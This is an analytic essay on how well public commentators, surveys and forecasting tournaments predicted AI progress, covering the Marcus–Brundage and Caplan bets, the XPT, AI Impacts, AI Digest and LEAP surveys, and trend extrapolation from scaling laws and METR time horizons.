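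Marcus tried again in April 2024, betting $1 million against Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* reports that an investor raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't answer, and Marcus would have won. But Musk's forecast was among the most extreme, so betting against it took very little foresight.

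### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, did accept a bet with Marcus. They published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. They allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. The list excludes robotics tasks such as cooking.

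At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. If he thought his chance was 91% and he loses, his Brier score will be 0.83. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so he could take the bet with little confidence, and winning it would be weak evidence that he had judged the technology well. Early in 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83% chance.

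On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The evidence available in December supports a higher count.

| Task | Standing | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Open, probably within reach | Little direct evidence either way |
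| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Probably met | Mostly a test of reading comprehension, at which models are strong |
| 3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventions | Open | Models still make things up |
| 4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Met for small puzzle games | Full commercial games are a harder test |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Open, probably within reach | Software can check that a case exists, but not that a brief persuades |
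| 6. Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Partly met | Agents write much larger programs, but with bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Open | No convincing example, and no agreed test |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Open | The same |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Strong case | Depends on whether mathematics counts |
| 10. Convert proofs into checkable form | Met in substance | AI agents have converted two famous proofs |

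The evidence is strongest for the tenth task. A proof-checking program needs every step spelled out, including those that mathematicians skip because their readers can fill them in. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Claude Fable 5.2 later produced a version in 30 hours. On 26 October the company Axiom Math announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, and because a checker rejects faulty steps, the agents had to do more than transcribe.

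Neither result came from the test that Marcus and Brundage agreed on. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they narrowed the task to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that need only a limited amount of further reading. To pass, a system has to convert all 20 papers, which come from different fields. The two famous proofs are far longer than a typical paper and needed much material that no library contained, so the narrowed task should be easier. But a perfect score is still demanding, because a system that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

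The human effort seems to fit within the bet's limit of ten person-weeks. One researcher working for 11 days comes to less than two person-weeks. For the finite simple groups, three people working full time for 24 days would use up the limit.

The best candidate for the ninth task is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because an Anthropic model found the core method with no human input and the result overturned an assumption behind much other work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a weaker candidate, though more famous, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude. The judges will have to decide whether mathematics and theoretical computer science count as science. If they do, it would be hard to call these results less important than a typical Nobel discovery.

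On the fourth task, GPT-6 Astra and its successors have nearly perfect scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, at least in OpenAI's preferred set-up. But the task covers "almost any new video game", including long commercial games with fast action. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives some indication of how much progress remains, since it forecast an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could play Pokémon or a similarly hard game as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training for the game.

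The code task depends on how strictly the judges read "bug-free", since most human programs of this length contain bugs too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take people weeks or months. The agents completed them "not perfectly, but better than most people expected". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar point, but only about software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check. A compiler has a precise definition of correct behaviour, whereas the bet also allows for a non-expert user who may be unable to say exactly what the program should do.

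Marcus made his remark before GPT-6 Astra came out and before most of this evidence appeared, so his count was more defensible on 2 September than it is now. Even then, it was harsh on the novel task. In her review of 2025, jessicata had thought AI could perhaps pass that task.

Marcus is still more likely than not to win. Brundage can miss only two tasks, and the judges may well decide against him on the books and the screenplays. He would then need all eight of the others. If each had an independent 90% chance, his chance of getting all eight would be only 43%. Progress on one task probably goes with progress on others, which raises his chances, but not close to the 91% he needed. If Brundage loses, the main reasons may be poor literary quality and occasional invented facts, even though AI has done well on several of the tasks Marcus listed as the hardest.

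Marcus would probably have lost the bet he offered Musk, who ignored it, because it required only three tasks out of five in seven years. The bet that Brundage took requires eight out of ten in three years, so Marcus will probably win it. AI has in substance done the proof task in the Musk offer and has probably done the novel task, so by 2029 one general model would need to do only the film or the code task as well. Metaculus's forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

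### Caplan's exams

Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, had made more than 20 public bets by March 2024 without losing one, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024). In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he announced in *AI Bet!* a wager with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if it earns an A or A-minus on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam is flawed or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

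Caplan argued from base rates. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise and underdeliver, and that admiration for AI looked like mass hysteria. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, where an A starts at 60. Only three of his students had done better. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him.

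Caplan first suspected that his blog post containing the answers had got into the training data. Friends assured him that it hadn't, and he then ran a better test by giving GPT-4 the midterm for a new course that had no earlier exams. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. He still did the grading himself, and readers complained that some questions rewarded agreement with his politics, though it would be odd if that had helped a language model.

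The bet is formally still open. Caplan declined to concede in 2023 because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Early in 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold put his chance of winning at 7%. Models have improved so much since then that even 7% looks too high.

Caplan also recorded what he expected, which few people do. He wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. An even mix gives about an 11% chance (7 in 64) of at least five As in six exams, so he had allowed for losing. His larger mistake was about speed, since an A came about six years before he thought the odds of one would reach even.

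One loss after more than 20 wins is about what you'd expect from a 95% base rate. But his other bets were on subjects like economic growth, climate change and college attendance, so they aren't much of a test of his rule about new technologies. A reader of the first post pointed out the main problem with that rule, which is that someone who always predicts "no" will usually be right but will miss every technology that turns out to matter.

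Barnett also underestimated AI when he and Tamay Besiroglu bet on slower progress. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a Manifold page from early 2025, gave them a 2% chance of winning.

### Marking one's own predictions

Self-graded lists avoid selective quotation if the forecaster publishes the whole list in advance, but the forecaster still decides what counts as correct. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus wrote that nearly all his predictions about neural networks since 2001 had "held true". For 2024 he made seven short predictions and claimed a perfect score, then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique.

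Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version better described what had happened. He gave Marcus 3.25 out of seven.

| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's credit | Point in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | Habryka counted more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Whether reasoning models count |
| Price wars | 1 | None |
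| Very little protection from competitors for anyone | 0.8 | The leading companies stayed the same |
| No robust solution to made-up facts | 1 | None |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Whether trials count as adoption |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Whether Nvidia counts |

Writing down the opposite of a prediction is useful because it makes the grader say what failure would have looked like. The second prediction does badly on this test, since o1 and o3 were both announced in 2024. Marcus replied that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as the yardstick when nearly everyone thought it was imminent. He has a point, because a prediction market in January 2024 gave a 76% chance of GPT-5 within the year, so he beat the crowd on that question. His prediction combines a good forecast about a product with a bad one about progress, and the two should get separate grades.

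The method also depends on defining each claim's opposite fairly. Habryka defined the opposite of "modest" adoption as either almost none or one of the fastest adoptions of any technology in American history. This leaves out the middle, where many companies try a technology and some keep it. He also counted Nvidia's huge profits when judging the claim of "modest profits". Among only the companies that make the models, the claim was still wrong, but because the leading ones were losing money.

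Habryka allowed that a score of four out of seven would also be reasonable, which seems about right once Marcus gets some credit for GPT-5. Marcus's correct predictions were mostly about products and prices, and his clearest miss was about capability.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, has used a stricter format. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed it every New Year since. Each entry gives a date by which something will happen, a date before which it won't, or a statement that he won't live to see it. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would generally agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. In January 2024 he marked this as fulfilled by large language models. The timing was impressive for a forecast that predates GPT-2, but language models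 are a form of deep learning, so the prediction had not literally come true. He is most sceptical about robots. In September 2026 he told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

Stated probabilities would settle some of these arguments. In each of five fields, *Hurtling through 2026* named an easier task that it gave about an 80% chance of happening within the year and a harder one that it gave about 20%. A well-calibrated forecaster should see about five of the ten come true and average a Brier score of 0.16. If all ten came true, that would suggest poor calibration, although the same result looks like skill on a list without probabilities, such as Marcus's.

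Todd, whose forecasts were on the optimistic side, graded both the direction and the size of his predictions. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress, including reinforcement learning and AI agents, would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but he marked his numbers for 2026 as too low. A simple count of correct predictions would have hidden that error.

### Counting 2,218 claims

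The largest record of Marcus's opinions is a dataset that Dave Goldblatt (2026) described in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. It contains 2,218 claims that language models extracted from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Each entry records the claim's date, subject, type and any deadline. The grades reflect the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

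Goldblatt explained in a discussion on the forum Hacker News, which frontpage copied, that two separate procedures produced the grades. Claude judged all 2,218 claims on its own, and ChatGPT compared 164 themes with documents from AI companies as a more conservative check. A further step reconciled the two. He said the procedures agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws and a financial bubble, but disagreed on borderline cases.

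Goldblatt concluded that Marcus is more right than wrong where the evidence can be checked. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms, including those of the security flaws. The evidence supported 57% of the 120 claims about models making things up and contradicted 41% of the 63 claims about a bubble. Goldblatt thought the evidence weighed most heavily against the claims that deep learning is hitting a wall, which Marcus made more often as contrary evidence accumulated.

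No person checked the grades, and the Claude procedure stored its verdicts without reasons or sources. One claim graded as supported is that Tesla's product names mislead customers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt replied to a critic that crash investigations provide real evidence for this, but conceded that the dataset includes none of it. He called the dataset "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict". Company documents are also a poor standard for judging criticism of the same companies. And if Marcus is right that language models are unreliable, the favourable grades they gave his claims are weak evidence of his accuracy.

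A more basic problem is that many of the claims in the dataset describe the present, and some are trivial. One supported claim is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand, and it counts as much as a prediction that could have failed. Repetition also inflates the count, because a writer who points out in 100 posts that chatbots make things up can get credit for 100 correct claims.

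A hypothetical critic makes 900 claims about current faults, of which 80% are right, and 100 forecasts that models will not gain some ability, of which 20% are right. The critic's overall score is 74%. If the 900 claims repeat 30 distinct points and the 100 forecasts repeat 20, with the same success rates, counting each point once lowers the overall score to 56%. The score on forecasts is 20% either way. A critic can therefore score well across a whole newsletter but badly on predicting what AI will do next.

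Grading claims separately also rewards the true premises of a failed argument. "GPT-3 makes things up" was true, and Marcus used observations like it to argue that the whole approach was near its limits. In a count, he gains several points for the observations and loses one for the conclusion, although readers would have acted on the conclusion. A Hacker News reader suggested linking the claims in such an argument and discounting true ones used to support a false one. That would be fairer as long as the grader treated enthusiasts the same way, because they also surround bold forecasts with safe remarks, such as that models are improving quickly.

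The March cut-off came before GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and the autumn's mathematical results, so claims about what neural networks can't do would probably get lower grades now. But some of the bubble claims may have failed only because no crash had happened yet. On 5 November 2026, when AI shares fell sharply, *Marcus on AI* (2026) ran a headline saying that the bubble "may finally have popped".

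## Did surveys and forecasting tournaments make the same errors?

Surveys and forecasting tournaments mostly made the same errors as the public statements. Groups of experts and skilled forecasters who were asked for dates and probabilities usually underestimated language models, and their largest errors were on mathematics. The main exception is a survey whose respondents predicted several 2025 benchmark scores almost exactly. These studies are a useful check on the public statements because the organisers chose the questions, knew who was answering and kept every answer, including those that journalists would not have quoted.

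### Two benchmarks in 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. He asked superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, how well the best model would do on two benchmarks by June 2022. The first, MATH, has competition problems for strong high-school students, and the best model had solved about 7% of them when the benchmark came out. The second, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 had scored 44% on it, and guessing would score about 25%.

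According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the contestants expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but it got 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model got 68%.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the contestants did, so the contestants' lack of specialist knowledge probably wasn't the problem. The paper that introduced MATH had given people a reason to forecast low. It found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that if this continued, developers would need better algorithms to make much progress.

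In mid-2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year. This time the MATH result was slightly below the middle of his range and the MMLU result slightly above it. He seems to have learned from the first miss, although two results are too few to be sure.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences told Katja Grace of AI Impacts when they thought AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In 2023 Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late, and he judged them "just right" overall. They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

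The errors balanced out because, as Planned Obsolescence pointed out, the researchers had expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language and programming. For example, they thought AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and neither had happened when Alexander wrote. Anyone using the survey to judge language models would have needed to know about the underestimate in language and programming, which the average didn't show.

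Alexander also seems to have judged the 2016 researchers too favourably. They expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, but the proofs of autumn 2026 came 40 years earlier. He couldn't have counted this error in 2023. An early assessment can count every near date that AI has missed, but not most of the distant dates that will turn out to be too late, so it makes a group look more optimistic than it was.

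Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and Alexander judged the new answers very poor. By the time he wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median predicted date. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already reached some milestones when the researchers answered. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027.

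The respondents may have taken these for trick questions, but that can't explain why their median forecasts were four to ten years for five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The researchers also brought their forecast for the theorem forward to 2037, a large correction but still 11 years too late.

Surveys of this kind are even less dependable on human-level AI. In 2016 the researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the median for every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between AI Impacts' 2022 survey and its next one a year later. They also estimate that wording alone can move an answer by 10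 to 15 years. Language models drafted their review, and researchers at the RAND Corporation checked it.

In each of the first two surveys, about one in five of the people Grace invited replied. Those who replied may have differed from those who didn't, and nobody can tell in which direction.

### The 2022 tournament

Survey respondents have little reason to think hard, but participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, had more. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes how 169 superforecasters and experts worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and revised them, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped forecasting on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

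In September 2025 the institute published a study of how accurate the participants had been on the 38 questions with known answers. Its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
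| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

After four months of organised argument, some of the world's best forecasters gave a 2.3% chance to something that then happened, which gives them a Brier score of 0.95. A commentator who said "never" would do slightly better, at 0.94, if the auditor reads "never" as a 3% chance. The experts, who forecast 8.6%, score 0.84.

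The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the rest of the tournament. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

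The comparison between the two groups on AI is less reliable than it looks in the table, because few AI specialists took part. Between five and nine of them answered the questions about when very advanced AI would arrive. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, around a median of 2060, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%, around a median of 2046. The superforecasters' growing agreement isn't good evidence that they were right, because people who talk to each other for four months can converge without becoming more accurate.

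### A survey that got 2025 nearly right

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI's progress over the coming year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI later compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems, with experts' level set at 1 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
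| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This survey is the best evidence against the claim that everyone always expects too little. The respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too optimistic about a third. They underestimated the OSWorld score by nearly 13 points and the Cybench score by 20, their largest miss on a benchmark. Cybench tests hacking, and some respondents had thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on it.

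The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, whose reported score was far above the previous record. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

The respondents were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half predicted benchmark results no better than those who expected such machines later, and if anything slightly worse. The respondents shared a close interest in AI, and they had to look only one year ahead.

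The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. They predicted about half the revenue that the companies reached, partly because AI Digest had given them an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks the main reason was that many respondents had assumed revenue would double or triple as before, when it grew almost fivefold. They also overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

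In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor evaluated individuals who had published predictions about 2025 on their own initiative, and found that most had made the opposite error, overestimating AI's progress. She noted that people who expect something impressive soon are more likely to make a notable prediction about it, the same selection effect that makes famous predictions about AI more optimistic than typical ones.

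### Mathematics by 2054

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI did so in the autumn of 2026. This holds even without OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because the Riemann hypothesis is also a Millennium Prize Problem.

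The median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late for a solution that came within two years, which is a very bad miss for people who built AI systems for a living. A typical respondent, who thought success by 2054 as likely as not, could still have given it a few per cent chance by 2026, but that would also have been far too low.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who forecast alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

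That forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 because the event happened, but it would have got the same score if the proof had come in 2039. With such a distant deadline, the score doesn't show how slow the forecaster expected progress to be, so the median date in the AI Impacts survey is more informative. The LEAP experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave the event less than 30%, which scores 0.49 or worse, and another quarter gave it more than 81%, which scores below 0.04.

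### Coding and the time horizon

The LEAP panellists also underestimated progress on most of the near-term benchmarks. They expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 75% in 2030, but models passed that score in 2026. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

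A reader of the institute's article thought the jump was less dramatic than it sounded. The set had only 15 problems, so each one was worth nearly seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had forecast 14% for 2026, or about two problems, so their forecast was still too low.

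METR's time horizon is a broader measure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to a model's results and finds the task length at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours. That is how long a skilled person would need for the task, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only three hours and six minutes at 80%. The tasks also have clear goals and results that METR can check, so the horizon is little guide to how long a model could do ordinary office work unsupervised.

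LEAP's question concerned the 80% figure. The record was an hour and a half when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its eighth survey on 20 April 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published the Mythos result on 8 May, before the survey closed. The result was already above the public's forecast and less than half an hour below the other two, with nearly eight months of the year left.

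Superforecasters expected faster progress than the other groups on two questions. Asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success, they gave a median of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In LEAP's fifth survey, they also gave the earliest median date, 2028, for AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting skill. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that awards the title of superforecaster, objects to describing this view as "bullish".

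De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters by July 2026. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models still couldn't compete on social and political questions. AI forecasters have not necessarily overtaken humans, but 2028 now looks like a late estimate for when they will.

### Todd's ranking of the groups

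In October 2026 Todd, who had joined LEAP as a forecaster the previous summer, compared different groups' forecasts over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He thought that anyone who took their predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done pretty well.

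The ranking of the first three groups is fairly reliable because they answered the same questions on the same dates, although their order can change from one question to another, as the time-horizon answers show. The company leaders did not answer those questions, so Todd had to use their public remarks, and their place in the ranking depends on which remarks he chose.

Revenue fits Todd's general finding, except for his own forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, projected that the largest company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own median for the leading companies was $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out too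 high.

One apparent underestimate was partly due to the starting figure that the organisers gave forecasters. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. The organisers had told them that the starting point was 2%, so they thought they were predicting a doubling. The economists behind the 2% figure later revised their estimates, and the middle of the new range is 4.1%, which would make the 4% forecast a prediction of almost no change.

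Most forecasters were right about the wider economy. They, including Todd, had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd sees none. They deserve some credit, because many people had predicted mass unemployment. But this was an easier forecast than the ones about benchmarks, because national output and employment usually change slowly. Predicting little change was also one of the two simple rules that individual forecasters failed to beat in the 2022 tournament.

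### Ranges that were too narrow

Forecasters can be far too confident even when they don't tend to overestimate or underestimate. In November 2024, Nicholas Carlini complained in *You should forecast the future of AI* that many people he spoke to had very confident opinions about AI's future and would have been just as confident five years earlier. Carlini, who was later the first author of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, invited readers to put numbers on their views. For each question about a quantity, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

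If people judge their own uncertainty well, about one answer in ten should fall outside their 90% ranges. Carlini found that far more did, some above and some below, so excessive caution can't be the whole problem. People are overconfident whether they are certain that progress will stall or certain that it will explode.

The AI Digest respondents did much better. They could add a range that they were 80% sure of, and an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. However, fewer than two in five respondents gave a usable range, and they were probably the more careful ones. The respondents were also all forecasting the same outcomes. If the year's best FrontierMath score had been 70%, many ranges would have missed together, so 130 ranges for one benchmark are much weaker evidence of good judgement than one person's ranges for 130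 different questions.

### What a panel shows about one person's remark

Panels are most useful for measuring how surprising an event was. Marcus's dismissal of Eric Schmidt's mathematics forecast as "pure fantasy" scored between 0.72 and 0.94. But Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP, scored 0.86 for giving such a breakthrough a 7% chance, and the typical researcher in the December 2024 survey did not expect one until the 2050s. Marcus was badly wrong, but so was nearly everyone, which makes his remark weak evidence that he is a worse judge of AI than other experts. Schmidt likewise deserves more credit for this forecast than he would for one that most experts shared.

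In the 2022 tournament, combining everyone's forecasts into a median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. An expert whose remark proves less accurate than a panel's median may therefore still have done better than most of the panel's members. LEAP's medians don't show how much its members disagree. Differences between experts account for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

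The number of misses can mislead too, because misses on MATH, MMLU, the Mathematical Olympiad, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon are closer to one large error than to six separate ones. Many of the same improvements in training raised all six results, so a person who underestimated those improvements would have missed on all of them.

Panels are of little help with arguments from principle, because their organisers ask for dates, scores and probabilities that they can check. When LEAP asked about the cognitive limitations of AI models, it had its experts predict what percentage of them would agree, by the end of 2030, that each limitation on a list was serious. The answers will show what experts think of the models, not whether a program trained on text can understand a story. Questions about future opinion are also easy to misreport. LEAP's first report said that the average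 expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The organisers had actually asked what the panellists themselves would say in 2030, and the average expert expected 23% of them to choose the "rapid" description. The organisers corrected the wording after readers complained.

A panel also can't show what a particular speaker would have said with more time and no audience. LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, while a professor who gets a call from a reporter on release day may have five. Todd is one of the few people who have made both public statements and formal forecasts. He published an essay in March 2025 that many readers dismissed as hype, and he gave LEAP his forecasts a few months later. His predictions for coding and mathematics were too low in both.

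## Which kinds of reasoning predicted better?

Todd's forecasts were too low because he misread trends in two ways, and he is unusual in having explained his mistakes. Few experts do that, but most give reasons for a prediction when they make it. The reasons are of five main kinds:

- extending a measured trend, as Gwern Branwen did when he expected larger models to keep improving;
- arguing from principle, as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did with their octopus;
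- generalising from observed failures, as Gary Marcus did with GPT-2's sums;
- testing a model by hand, as Sébastien Bubeck did with GPT-4;
- comparing a model with past hype, as Bryan Caplan did when he bet on his exams.

Extending past trends has best predicted what models would be able to do next. But people often combine several kinds of reasoning, so a correct prediction can rarely be credited to just one. The comparison also covers only a few forecasters, all judging the same technology over the same few years, so one period of fast progress could explain much of the difference.

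### Extending trends

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. They found that, as long as the model was a suitable size, loss fell as a power law in the computing power used for training:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. These scaling laws forecast loss well, and GPT-3's loss later that year was close to the extended line.

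Trends in loss were much less useful for predicting when a model would gain a particular skill. One reason is that loss is an average over all the tokens in ordinary text, and very few of them are answers to sums. A model can go from failing at three-digit addition to mastering it while its average loss barely changes.

The other reason is that long tasks require many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete a task of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps half the time. That is 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 steps when *p* is 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that progress can appear to slow on tests made of short questions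 even while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

Forecasters who want to know what models will do need a trend in the tasks models can complete. The best known is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and was around 110 minutes for o3. Extending the seven-month trend from o3's release in April 2025 gives about ten hours by September 2026, while doubling every four months gives about 35 hours.

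The faster trend was much closer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra, released that September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The figures come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added longer tasks because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which used its older set, had no reliable estimates above 16 hours. The change in tasks makes the comparison with o3 rough.

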